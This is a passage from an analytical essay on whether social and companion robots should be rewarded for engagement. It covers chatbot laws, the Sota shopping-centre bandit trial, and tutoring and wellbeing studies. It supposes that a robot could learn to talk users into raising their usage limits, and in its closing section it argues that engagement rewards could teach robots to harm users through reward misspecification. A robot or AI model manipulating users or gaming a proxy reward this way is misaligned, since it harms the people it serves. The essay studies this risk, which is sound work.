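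In September 2026 California replaced the provisions on minors with a stricter law, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. By default, the law limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. These duties start in July 2027. The law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243, so it can also apply to robots.

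The caps and prohibitions in Adam's Law apply to the chatbot's behaviour, not its reward. A chatbot trained to maximise turns could comply with the time limit and still learn to keep the user talking for the full hour. The law does require operators to assess the risks of the chatbot's design before release and to mitigate them, and a careful assessor would presumably ask about the reward. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a state bill used a definition of "sycophantic" that refers directly to optimising engagement, but Adam's Law does not define that term.

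A companion law, GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), clearly covers physical products. Until 2031, it bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot, and it defines a toy as a physical product for use in play by children under 16. A talking robot sold as a playmate would fall under the ban if it could sustain a relationship with the child, but one sold as a tutor might not, even if it behaved in much the same way.

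Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. Both bans can apply to a robot because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that influence physical environments. They cover distortion that is either the system's objective or only its effect, which can include a harmful tactic that a robot discovers by trial and error. But neither ban forbids an engagement reward as such, and it would be difficult to prove significant harm from a companion robot that is merely hard to stop using.

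In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures that come closer to regulating the reward itself. They cover AI products and services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, wording broad enough to include a talking robot. The draft would forbid providers from designing them with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A company that rewards its robot for long conversations could still argue that its goal is entertainment and that any dependence is a side effect. The final rules may differ from the draft.

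### Are caps arbitrary, unkind or paternalistic?

Any cap is somewhat arbitrary. Nothing in particular changes for a child between 55 and 60 minutes, and Intuition Robotics does not publish the number it chose for ElliQ. But a designer who avoids caps still has to choose weights, which are no less arbitrary. MuMMER's weights had large effects that few people would have predicted from reading them, whereas a carer or regulator can understand "four conversations a day" and argue that it should be six. The Lagrange multiplier also helps with this argument, because it is roughly the reward that one more conversation would bring.

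A more serious objection is that caps may reduce company for the people who need it most. In the example above, a ceiling of four lowers Anna's engagement by 21 points a day and Ben's by 42. If engagement reflects benefit, Ben, the lonelier of the two, loses twice as much. However, engagement may not reflect benefit, and Ben's strong response could equally be a sign of growing dependence. A limit like ElliQ's also restricts only the robot, so Ben can still start a conversation whenever he wants.

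That second reply works for most people, but not for someone whose depression or dementia makes it hard to start anything. The robot's approaches may be the main benefit for them. Redirecting them to other people does not always help either because, as Berlinger and colleagues point out, the people who mattered most to an older person may have died. It is probably best to set the ceiling for each person, with advice from someone who knows them, and to review it. This takes more work than setting one ceiling for everyone and brings back the problem of experts who disagree.

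Caps can also be paternalistic. ElliQ's code says that the user's wishes guide all interactions, but it also limits the robot's approaches. These principles conflict if the user asks for more contact than the limit allows. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that people may feel controlled rather than supported, and may lose trust in a robot, if it repeatedly overrides their preferences. Even the duty to promote human contact can be unwelcome to someone who enjoys being alone.

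The objection has little force against limits on the robot's conduct, because forbidding a robot to sell things, or to ask a fifth time after four refusals, does not stop a person from doing anything. It has more force against limits on how long an adult may use the robot. Adam's Law sets such limits for children and lets parents change them. But an operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the same defaults to everyone until it knows that a user is an adult.

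For most adults, the obvious compromise is to let them set their own limits. The robot must then have no influence over that choice. If it gets more reward when the limit is higher, it could learn to talk the user into raising it, perhaps by saying at the end of each day how much it had looked forward to another chat. Adam's Law addresses a version of this problem by requiring measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to get round parental controls. A designer could similarly protect adults' limits by keeping the setting where the robot cannot change it and barring the robot from bringing it up.

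## Does the choice of reward change how the robot behaves?

Arguments about what to reward assume that changing the reward would change how the robot behaves. It will if the new reward changes which strategy scores highest and the robot has enough conversations to learn which one that is. But rewarding the number of turns and rewarding user satisfaction might favour the same way of talking, or the strategies' scores might differ too little for the robot to identify the best one in a few hundred conversations.

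Only one public trial seems to have tested whether the choice of reward changes how a robot talks. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues gave a robot in a Japanese shopping centre three different rewards and compared what it learned from each.

### Six speaking styles and three rewards

The robot, Sota, is 28 cm tall and looks like a child. It stood beside the centre's floor map for 12 days, about eight hours a day, and had more than 1,400 encounters with visitors under the three rewards. Its job was to give directions, though it could also chat, and a language model generated what it said.

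At the start of each encounter, a bandit algorithm chose one of six speaking styles, each combining a speed with a level of detail. The speed was slow, normal or fast (0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 times the speech software's standard rate). The program prompted the language model to keep to short sentences for the concise styles and to add examples and explanations for the detailed ones.

Each of the three rewards was either 1 or 0. Under the first, the robot received 1 if the visitor rated the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet. A 5 didn't count because visitors in earlier studies had rated generously, and including it would have made most encounters successful. Under the second, the robot received 1 if the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks. Under the third, it received 1 if the robot and the visitor each took at least two turns, counting the robot's greeting as its first. Three of the researchers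 watched live video and decided by majority vote whether an encounter had met the second or third criterion.

The turns reward stops increasing after the second turn, so a twenty-turn conversation scores no higher than a two-turn one. The robot can learn from it which style gets people talking, but not how to keep them talking.

### How Thompson sampling picks a style

For each style, the program keeps two numbers, α and β, which start at 1 in the usual version. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. If r is the reward, the update is

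$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1 - r)$$

The two numbers, α and β, define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. The curve has a mean of α/(α + β) and narrows as results accumulate. Before each encounter, the program draws one random number from each style's distribution and uses the style with the highest draw. A style with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is tried again.

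Under the goodbye reward, the robot first used each style five times. Normal-concise ended in four goodbyes, slow-concise in three and fast-detailed in none. Each style starts at Beta(1, 1), so these three are now at Beta(5, 2), Beta(4, 3) and Beta(1, 6), with means of 0.71, 0.57 and 0.14. If their next draws were 0.52, 0.66 and 0.20 (invented numbers), and the draws for the other three styles were all below 0.66, the robot would speak slowly and concisely. If the visitor then left without a goodbye, slow-concise would move to Beta(4, 4) and its mean would fall from 0.57 to 0.50, while the other styles' distributions would stay the same.

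At this stage, a draw for fast-detailed would beat one for normal-concise only once in 132 times. Five failures had almost ruled out fast-detailed, but they are weak evidence. Even if all six styles had the same 36 per cent chance of a goodbye, the average under this reward, there would be about an even chance that at least one would start with five failures.

### What the robot learned

The table gives each style's success rate and the number of encounters in which the robot used it.

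| Style | Rating of 6 or 7 | Goodbye | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% of 44 | 33.3% of 96 | 59.6% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25.0% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% of 98 | 39.2% of 148 | 55.6% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% of 240 | 36.2% of 105 | 50.0% of 18 |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% of 16 | 38.6% of 114 | 44.4% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 59.8% of 117 |

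The robot behaved differently under the three rewards. It gave detailed answers in 67 per cent of encounters when learning from ratings, but only 25 per cent when learning from goodbyes. It spoke slowly in 17 per cent of encounters under the ratings reward and 44 per cent under the turns reward.

Song and colleagues conclude that no single style is best and that the style the robot learns depends on how success is defined. They suggest that visitors rated normal speed highly because it is familiar, and that concise answers let people finish and leave. They propose that slow speech encourages more turns by making the robot seem approachable, and that fast, detailed speech does so by giving people more to respond to.

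### Could the differences be luck?

The leading styles were nearly tied. Under the ratings reward, normal-concise beat normal-detailed by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. Under the turns reward, the top two styles differed by 0.2 points. Under the goodbye reward, four styles were within 6 points of each other, and the robot tried the other two only eight and nine times.

Thompson sampling can behave very differently from one run to the next when the options are equally good. Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, simulated experiments with two such options and found that the algorithm could send most participants to one of them. A standard test then produced a false positive in as many as 13 per cent of experiments, instead of the usual 5 per cent.

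More data do not necessarily fix this. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain why for the case of two equally good options. As results accumulate, the gap between the two estimates tends to shrink, but the spread of the random draws shrinks at about the same rate, so a lead that came from luck can keep biasing the choice. The share of encounters each option receives need not settle at one half or any other predictable value.

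Options that start badly also tend to look worse than they are. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that such algorithms give an option with good early luck more tries, which bring its average back down, while an option with bad early luck gets few tries to bring its average back up. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, found that this bias distorts statistical tests most when the tested option is tied for best, although the proof covers a family of algorithms that does not include Thompson sampling.

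Sota's results fit this pattern. Under the turns reward, missing data left only three or four opening trials per style. Slow-concise, normal-concise and fast-detailed succeeded in all ten of their opening trials, and the algorithm then used them in 90 per cent of later encounters. The opening trials may have identified the best styles correctly, but a few unlucky encounters could have produced the same outcome. The study ran the algorithm only once per reward, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of a lucky start.

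The conditions differed in location and timing as well as reward. Two ran at a time, on different floors, and the next began when one of them finished. Visitors on different floors and days may have wanted different things.

Song and colleagues also examined whether the best style depended on the situation. For example, they found that people on their own gave lower ratings than groups, and that the normal-detailed style did relatively well with people on their own. Ten of the 114 effects in their three statistical models reached the usual threshold for significance, but chance alone would produce about six. These findings are therefore better treated as ideas to test than as rules for a robot.

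### A comparison with random choice

The researchers also ran the robot for 450 encounters in which it chose styles at random. If learning had helped, the success rates should have been higher with it. In fact, they were almost the same:

| Reward | Learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 6 or 7 | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Goodbye | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| Two turns | 57.0% | 57.8% |

This comparison does not prove that learning failed, because the random trials ran mainly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays. If holiday visitors were easier to please, that could have hidden a real gain from learning. Song and colleagues considered the comparison unfair for this reason and put it in an appendix.

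The random trials are still useful for comparing styles with each other. Each style had 72 to 78 encounters, with none dropped after a bad start, and the researchers appear to have scored the same encounters on all three measures. Combining the concise and detailed versions gives a simple pattern:

| Speed | Rating of 6 or 7 | Goodbye | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 41% | 28% | 46% |
| Normal | 60% | 34% | 56% |
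| Fast | 73% | 49% | 71% |

Fast speech did best on every measure, and its lead over slow speech is too large to attribute to chance. With these visitors and enough data, the robot would have learned to speak fast under all three rewards, and only the level of detail might have differed.

This conflicts with much of what the robot learned. Slow-concise was its most common choice under the turns reward, but had the lowest rate of two-turn conversations in the random trials, at 40.5 per cent. Judging by each style's success rate on holidays, the robot would have succeeded there about 53 per cent of the time if it had used the six styles in the proportions it learned for turns, worse than choosing at random. Fast-detailed never led to a goodbye in eight tries during learning, but did so in 47 per cent of 74 random trials. The researchers attribute fast-detailed's failures during learning to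 detailed answers that prolong the conversation, but normal-detailed did almost as well as the leading style under the same reward.

Visitors rated slow speech lower than normal speech in both sets of data, by about 17 points during learning and 19 points in the random trials, so the ratings reward probably steered the robot away from slow speech for a good reason. There is only weak evidence that the other two rewards led to different styles because of what they measured.

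Perhaps holiday visitors like fast speech and weekday visitors do not. If so, the best style depends on who is listening at least as much as on the reward, and a robot that learned on weekdays would need retraining for the weekend.

### What a brief encounter can reveal

In the random trials, the speeds that drew people into a second turn also earned higher ratings. This offers some reassurance, at least for a robot that gives directions, that rewarding turns would not lead it to choose speeds that annoy people. The researchers did not report how visitors rated the robot while it was learning from turns, which would have been a more direct test.

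None of the three rewards measures whether visitors found the shop they were looking for or benefited from the encounter. A high rating could reflect that visitors found the small robot charming. The trial also treats every encounter as new, so it cannot show what happens when the same person talks to a robot every day for months. That person might tire of a fast-talking robot or come to rely on it, but the reward for the first encounter would be the same in either case.

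### Other comparisons on one robot

The reward has a clearer effect when the robot's options differ more than fast and slow speech do. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) had a Pepper robot spend 14 days learning to greet people in places such as a cafeteria. It could wait, look at someone, wave and say hello, or offer a handshake. A touch sensor in its hand detected whether the person accepted. The reward was 1 for a completed handshake, −0.1 for a failed one and 0 for anything else.

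The researchers then trained five networks that differed only in the penalty for failure, which was 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. With no penalty the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to try. Simple arithmetic predicts this. If p is the chance that the person accepts and c is the penalty, offering a hand earns more than waiting, leaving later rewards aside, when

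$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With no penalty for failure, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. A penalty of 0.1 requires a chance of at least 9 per cent, and a penalty of 1 requires 50 per cent. Three volunteers judged the networks' choices on recorded scenes and found those of the network trained with the 0.1 penalty the most appropriate. *Show, Attend and Interact* (2017) repeated the comparison with another type of network and got the same result.

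*Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) rewarded a robot when a second network correctly predicted what would happen after the robot's action, and compared versions of this reward called strict, neutral and kind. The neutral version produced the most acceptable behaviour, and the strict version led to unacceptable behaviour.

These studies show that changing a single number can shift a robot's behaviour from pushy to reluctant. They do not compare a reward for engagement with a reward for something else, which is what the debate is about. Stolarz and colleagues made that comparison for their therapy robot, but only with simulated users. *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots* (Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues, 2024) tested the desktop robot Mini with real people, but mainly measured how accurately the robot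 learned their preferences.

The best-controlled comparison of different kinds of reward used chatbots. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) describes eight chatbots that learned from the same recorded conversations, so differences between rewards could not be due to different visitors or a lucky start, as they could in the shopping centre. People then talked to the chatbots and scored them on five seven-point scales, including quality and empathy. The chatbot rewarded for positive feeling in users' replies had the highest total, 15.4 out of 35, compared with 13.6 for the one rewarded for long conversations and 13.0 for the one rewarded for users' votes. The margins of error were about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The chatbot rewarded for votes may have done poorly because users seldom voted, which left it with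 little to learn from.

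## Do people who engage more with a robot benefit more?

Rewarding engagement as a proxy for benefit is mostly harmless if the two rise and fall together. Designers have often assumed that they do. Del Duchetto and colleagues, who built the engagement sensor for the museum guide robot Lindsey, treated it as known that higher engagement produces better learning. But the people who engage most may differ from everyone else in ways unrelated to the robot, so comparing heavy and light users can overstate or understate the benefit of engagement.

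In the invented example below, two care homes each have a heavy user and a light user of the same robot. Talking to it has no effect in the first home. In the second, every ten minutes of talking a day raises a person's mood by a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

| Resident | Minutes a day with the robot | Mood without it | Mood with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First home, sociable | 40 | 8 | 8 |
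| First home, reserved | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Second home, lonely | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| Second home, contented | 10 | 7 | 7.25 |

In the first home, the heavy user is happier than the other resident, although the robot does nothing for either of them. In the second, the robot helps the heavy user four times as much as her neighbour, but she is still the less happy of the two.

A learning program chooses between strategies, not between people. What matters for the reward is therefore whether the strategies that engage a person most are also the ones that benefit that person most. Let b(a) be the average benefit of strategy a, and let a_E be the strategy with the highest average engagement. The cost of rewarding engagement is then

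$$\text{loss} = \max_a b(a) - b(a_E)$$

If the most engaging strategy is also the most beneficial, optimising for engagement loses no benefit. To measure any loss, researchers need to vary the robot's behaviour between similar people and record both engagement and benefit. A few studies come close, most of them about learning.

### Watching the robot instead of the lesson

In *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2015) taught 45 children aged 7 and 8 about prime numbers on a large touchscreen. One group had a sociable Nao robot that looked at the child, used the child's name and gave extra practice on whatever the child found hard. Another had an awkward Nao that avoided eye contact and waved halfway through sentences. A third heard the same lesson from the screen alone, and a fourth only practised division. Each group had 11 or 12 children, and a session with a robot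 lasted about 17 minutes.

| Group | Seconds per minute looking at the robot | Test score before (out of 12) | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable robot | 12.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Awkward robot | 8.9 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Screen only | – | 5.9 | 7.4 |

The children with the awkward robot improved more than those with the sociable one, although a robot rewarded for gaze would have learned to be sociable. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that the sociable robot distracted the children. While it explained prime numbers, with the worked examples on the screen, the children looked at it for 27 seconds a minute, compared with 17 for the awkward robot. Afterwards, 17 per cent of the children with the sociable robot said that it had been like a teacher, compared with 64 per cent of those with the awkward one.

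This is weak evidence that a sociable robot can harm learning, although it is often cited as such. The improvement was statistically significant with the awkward robot and not with the sociable one, but Kennedy and colleagues did not test the two improvements against each other. They differ by about 0.8 points, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The sociable robot also gave half as many reminders of the lesson, because it gave them only after mistakes. The study does show that a robot can attract much more attention without a detectable gain in learning.

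Sociable behaviour can also help. In a thesis covering several experiments, *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children*, Kennedy (2017) found that children generally learned more when a robot used more of the behaviours that make a speaker seem close and attentive, but these cues also had to fit together. In an experiment by Szafir and Mutlu, a robot monitored students' brain activity and raised its voice or gestured when their attention dropped. Their recall was 43 per cent better than in the baseline condition. Its cues were meant to restore lost attention, whereas the sociable Nao attracted children's attention when they needed to look elsewhere.

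### Productive engagement

Nasir, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *What if Social Robots Look for Productive Engagement?*, argue that a teaching robot should aim for the level of engagement that maximises learning, which they call productive engagement, rather than the highest level. They think that people can fall short of this level or overshoot it. In one of their examples, apprentices in warehouse logistics practised on a table with movable models. They performed better than others who used pencil and paper but learned no more, apparently because they were too busy moving things around to reflect. The teachers then had to interrupt the activity to make them think.

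To look for productive engagement, Nasir and colleagues had 68 pupils aged 9 to 12 play a game in pairs. The pupils had to connect Swiss gold mines by railway as cheaply as possible, a standard problem in computer science. A robot gave instructions and occasional hints. The researchers measured 28 aspects of each pair's behaviour, including how much they talked, where they looked, how often they smiled and which tracks they built and removed. A program then grouped the pairs by behaviour without using their test results.

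The program found three groups, not counting one with only two pairs. All three did about equally well in the game, but one learned less about the underlying problem than the other two. Only one of these two differences was statistically significant, though the other fell just short. The pairs that learned more tended to talk and interrupt each other more, with fewer long pauses. Rewarding a robot for success in the game would have done little to make it treat the groups differently.

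A measure chosen because it correlates with learning in one dataset has to be tested on other pupils, and a robot has to be able to raise it. Nasir, Bruno and Dillenbourg (2024) tested both requirements in *Social robots as skilled ignorant peers for supporting learning*. They turned the earlier findings into a score that a robot could calculate during the game, and recruited 136 new pupils aged 9 to 14. The main analysis covered 52 pairs, half with a robot called Harry and half with one called Hermione.

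Neither robot could solve the problem, but both could suggest that the pupils talk to each other, explore other routes or reflect on what they had tried. Harry made a random suggestion every two to four minutes. Hermione spoke only when the engagement score fell below a threshold, and chose a suggestion to suit what the pair was doing.

| | Harry | Hermione |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with above-average learning | 18 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
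| Rise in learning per unit of engagement score | 0.39 (significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Did suggestions predict the score? | No | Some did, in both directions |

Learning did not differ significantly between the robots. With Harry, the more productively engaged pairs learned more, but the number and type of his suggestions did not predict engagement, so he does not appear to have caused the differences in engagement between pairs. With Hermione, pairs that received more suggestions to talk had higher engagement scores and pairs that received more suggestions to reflect had lower ones, but the scores did not predict learning. Neither robot's results therefore showed both a link between its suggestions and engagement and a link between engagement and learning.

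The contrast between the robots is uncertain. Nasir and colleagues did not test whether 0.39 and 0.09 differ significantly, and the published p-values suggest that they may not. The analysis of suggestions also covered only the pairs that had learned most. Because Hermione spoke only when engagement was low, a link between her suggestions and the score could partly reflect the low engagement that prompted them. Still, of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the assumption behind rewarding a tutor for engagement, and its results do not support that assumption.

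### A tutor rewarded for being thanked

Unlike those two experiments, the one in *When robot personalisation does not help* (Gao, Barendregt and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning. A Pepper robot helped 24 adults, mostly computer scientists, with nonograms, puzzles solved by filling in squares on a grid. When someone seemed stuck, the robot could offer information, practical help, emotional support or a remark to protect their self-esteem. The reward combined how quickly people solved the puzzles with whether they said "thank you", which the researchers had asked them to do when they liked what the robot said.

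The robot learned with a bandit algorithm called Exp3. It keeps a weight for each option and chooses options with higher weights more often. After choosing option a and receiving reward R, it updates that option's weight:

$$w_a \leftarrow w_a \, e^{\gamma R/(K p_a)}$$

K is the number of options (four here), p_a is the probability that the robot chose option a, and γ controls how much the robot experiments. Dividing by p_a gives a rarely chosen option a larger boost when it succeeds, which makes up for how seldom the robot tries it.

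Half the participants had this robot, and half had one that chose its support at random. Everyone solved three puzzles alone before the sessions and three afterwards. The average solving time fell by 129 seconds with the learning robot and by 154 seconds with the random one. The difference was not significant, and with only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

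Gao and colleagues also concluded that people preferred the random robot's variety, but the comparison behind this conclusion is questionable. They converted each person's ratings of the four kinds of support into percentages and measured how closely the robot's choices matched them. Someone who rates three kinds 4 out of 5 and the fourth 5 out of 5 gets percentages of 23, 23, 23 and 31. A robot that chose at random would match these almost perfectly, while one that always gave the person's favourite would score badly. People did rate the random robot higher on one question about engagement, but not on engagement overall.

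Personalisation worked better in a primary school where Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) placed robots as learning companions. Children learned more of an unfamiliar subject from a robot that adapted to them, and they also seemed to accept it more readily. But that robot adapted the pace of the material as well as its manner, and the pace alone could account for the extra learning.

### What the larger body of learning research adds

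A recent meta-analysis shows that robots can teach, but not whether they teach better when people engage with them more. In *Social robots*, De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) collected 146 studies of robots that taught cognitive skills, 78 of which had a control group. They reported results as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. People taught by a robot did much better than people who received no teaching (d = 0.75). Robots that assisted a human teacher had a large advantage over a teacher alone (0.88), but robots that replaced the teacher had no advantage (−0.06).

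Robots did not do better than the teachers they replaced, which suggests that a robot's appeal is not enough to improve learning, although teachers can be engaging too. The meta-analysis excluded emotional outcomes, so it did not examine whether more engaging robots taught more. *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario* (2026) notes that robots often improve motivation and engagement without producing better learning than the alternatives. The last session with Ahmad and colleagues' snakes-and-ladders robot fitted this pattern.

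### Wellbeing

Studies of wellbeing rely mostly on self-reports, unlike studies of children's learning, which can use tests. Jeong, Alghowinem and colleagues (2020), in *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing*, put Jibo robots in the rooms of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each robot led seven sessions of three to six minutes, with exercises such as writing down three good things that had happened. Of the 42 students who enrolled, 35 finished, taking 12 days on average.

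Among the students who stayed in the study, the average score on a wellbeing questionnaire rose from 21.3 to 26.0, and mood rose from 6.8 to 7.6. Drop-out cannot explain the rise in wellbeing, because the average gain would still have been 3.9 points instead of 4.7 if the seven who left had not changed. A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The gain was almost twice the standard deviation of the students' initial scores, which is surprisingly large for less than an hour of conversation. Some of it may have come from the time of term, or from students giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

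The study also cannot show whether more use brought more benefit, because everyone who finished had completed the same seven sessions. If another study found that heavier users improved more, personality might explain the link. In this study, mood improved significantly among the more conscientious and less anxious students but not among the others. Conscientious people might also be more likely to keep using a robot, so heavy users could improve more even if the extra use did nothing for them.

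A later trial had a comparison group and lasted longer. In *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-being*, Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues (2023) gave each of 70 people one of three robots for eight weeks. One was only an assistant, another also taught wellbeing exercises like a coach, and the third offered the same exercises as a supportive friend. They reported that the friendly robot built the strongest therapeutic alliance, meaning a bond with the user and agreement about what they are working on, and that its users' wellbeing improved.

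This is the best evidence here in favour of rewarding engagement, because the coach and the friend offered the same exercises and differed mainly in manner. A robot that had learned to strengthen the relationship would probably have helped people more. But alliance is different from time spent talking, since someone can trust a robot, agree with its advice and need only five minutes a day with it. A reward for session length would favour a robot that talked for an hour instead.

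Axelsson and colleagues describe an experiment that points to the same conclusion. During a wellbeing exercise, people disclosed more about themselves to a robot than to a smart speaker, and only the robot improved their mood. However, the robot's physical presence could have caused both effects. Better mood after an exercise also does not show that people's lives will be better months later.

How much people like a robot coach is also an imperfect guide to how much they benefit. In a study cited by *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), people gave positive feedback on both a human and a robot mindfulness coach, but rated the human significantly higher. Those with more neurotic personalities enjoyed the sessions less. Some of the people who most need help may therefore enjoy the sessions least, and a robot rewarded for enjoyment could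 learn to concentrate on the people who are easiest to please.

Even for one person, the amount of conversation is an ambiguous sign of benefit. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human–AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 students who used a text-based coach for a week, to learn how a robot coach should behave. The students sent between 23 and 110 messages each. Some said they were leaving to work for a couple of hours, which ends a conversation but is a good result for a coach meant to help with everyday goals. Five students kept returning to the same worry, such as an interview that had gone badly, and each return added messages. The study did not measure whether students who used the coach more felt better at the end.

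Some studies of older people also report engagement as a result in its own right. In *Let's make up a story* (Hsu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), 16 residents of a memory care facility made up stories with a robot controlled by a hidden person. Over 19 sessions, residents treated the robot as a companion and talked about their families, work and beliefs. This suggests the activity can prompt reflection, which may be valuable in itself, but without a comparison group, the study could not show whether the robot improved anyone's wellbeing.

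The maker of the ElliQ robot has reported overall figures for use and loneliness, but these cannot show whether the people who talked to it most benefited most. Testing that would require measuring each person's loneliness before and after, recording how much they used the robot, and comparing them with similar people who didn't have one. The analysis would also have to include people who stopped using the robot, because those who kept using it are likely to be the ones who found it helpful.

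Of these wellbeing studies, only the trial by Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues both included a comparison robot and lasted more than a few weeks. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues also say there is limited evidence that robots can support people's emotional health over time.

### Enough engagement, or a sign that something is working

The learning results fit the view that people need only enough engagement to follow what the robot is doing. Further attention to the robot may even distract them from the task. Nasir and colleagues also suggest that engagement may predict learning only above some minimum level.

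A designer who accepts this could stop rewarding engagement once there is enough of it:

$$R = \min(E, c)$$

Here E is engagement and c is the level that the activity requires. With c at 0.6, a robot gains no reward by raising engagement from 0.6 to 0.9, but still loses reward if engagement falls to 0.3. This removes the incentive to make each moment more absorbing, but the robot still has an incentive to prolong the conversation because every extra turn could earn 0.6. Nobody has measured what c should be, and it probably differs between a child learning to count and a widower who wants company.

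Engagement may also be a result of benefit. A student who sleeps better after a gratitude exercise has a reason to do another, and a child who has begun to understand a puzzle may become more absorbed in it. In that case, heavy users have benefited more, but making someone use the robot more would not help them. Engagement would be useful for monitoring whether a robot is helping but risky as a reward, because the robot could raise it without helping the student, such as by greeting them more often.

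Measuring engagement and wellbeing every week could help researchers tell whether engagement improves wellbeing or results from it. If engagement this week predicts wellbeing next week among people whose current wellbeing is the same, engagement may be contributing to wellbeing. If wellbeing predicts later engagement instead, engagement is more likely to be a result. Both effects can also occur at once. Weekly data can still mislead, because a visit from a grandchild might reduce someone's conversations with the robot and raise their mood for days.

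### A trial that would decide it

A better test would give everyone the same robot with the same dialogue strategies, but randomly assign how it chooses between them. One group's robot would learn from a reward for engagement, another's from a reward for progress towards a goal the user had chosen, and the third's would follow a written policy without learning. Random assignment would spread sociable, lonely and conscientious people across all three groups.

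The researchers would first need to check that the different rewards lead to different behaviour, which the trial with Sota could not clearly establish. It would help to train the policies in advance and then run a pilot study to confirm that the engagement policy engages people more. Otherwise, if wellbeing were equal in the three groups, the researchers would learn nothing about the effect of engagement.

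Assessors who do not know which robot each person has should measure wellbeing before the robot arrives and again after perhaps three and six months. They should record loneliness, daily functioning and contact with other people as well as mood, and follow up everyone who stopped using the robot. A final measurement after the robot is removed would show whether any benefit lasted and whether people had come to depend on the robot.

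Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups at the usual threshold for significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. A modest difference of 0.3 requires about 174 people per group, or 232 if a quarter of them drop out, which makes nearly 700 for three groups. The eight-week trial had 70 in total. Two groups would be cheaper, but the written policy is worth including. If people with the engagement-trained robot talked to it more but fared worse than those whose robot was trained on their own goals, that alone would not show that the engagement reward had harmed them. They might still be better off than with a robot that had learned nothing.

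## Could an engagement reward teach a robot to harm its user?

A robot rewarded for engagement might only waste some of its user's time or, more worryingly, it might learn to make the user worse off because this brings more reward. None of the studies described so far found a robot doing this. The reasons to take the risk seriously come from an argument, some mathematics and experiments in simulation.

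An engagement reward could teach a robot to harm its user because engagement is a proxy for what is good for the user. Some strategies raise engagement without helping the user, and some of those do harm. A learning program can find these harmful strategies, and the robot will end up using them unless something stops it, such as an off switch or an attentive designer. This argument doesn't apply to a robot if any of the steps fails, which is probably the case for many robots.

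### The reward is a proxy

Designers settle for a proxy largely because benefits arrive late. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem in training language models, because when progress appears weeks after a conversation, the program has no good way to determine which remarks led to it.

One reply is that every usable reward is a proxy, including a test score, and most proxies do no harm. A reward can misstate how much good a story does and still correctly rank it above an apology. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified only if it fails to rank outcomes in the order the designers would. In the random trials with Sota, the shopping-centre robot, fast speech did better on both turns and visitors' ratings. In a chat meant to entertain, engagement is close to the goal itself.

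However, a ranking that holds among ordinary strategies may not hold among those that optimisation finds. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control.

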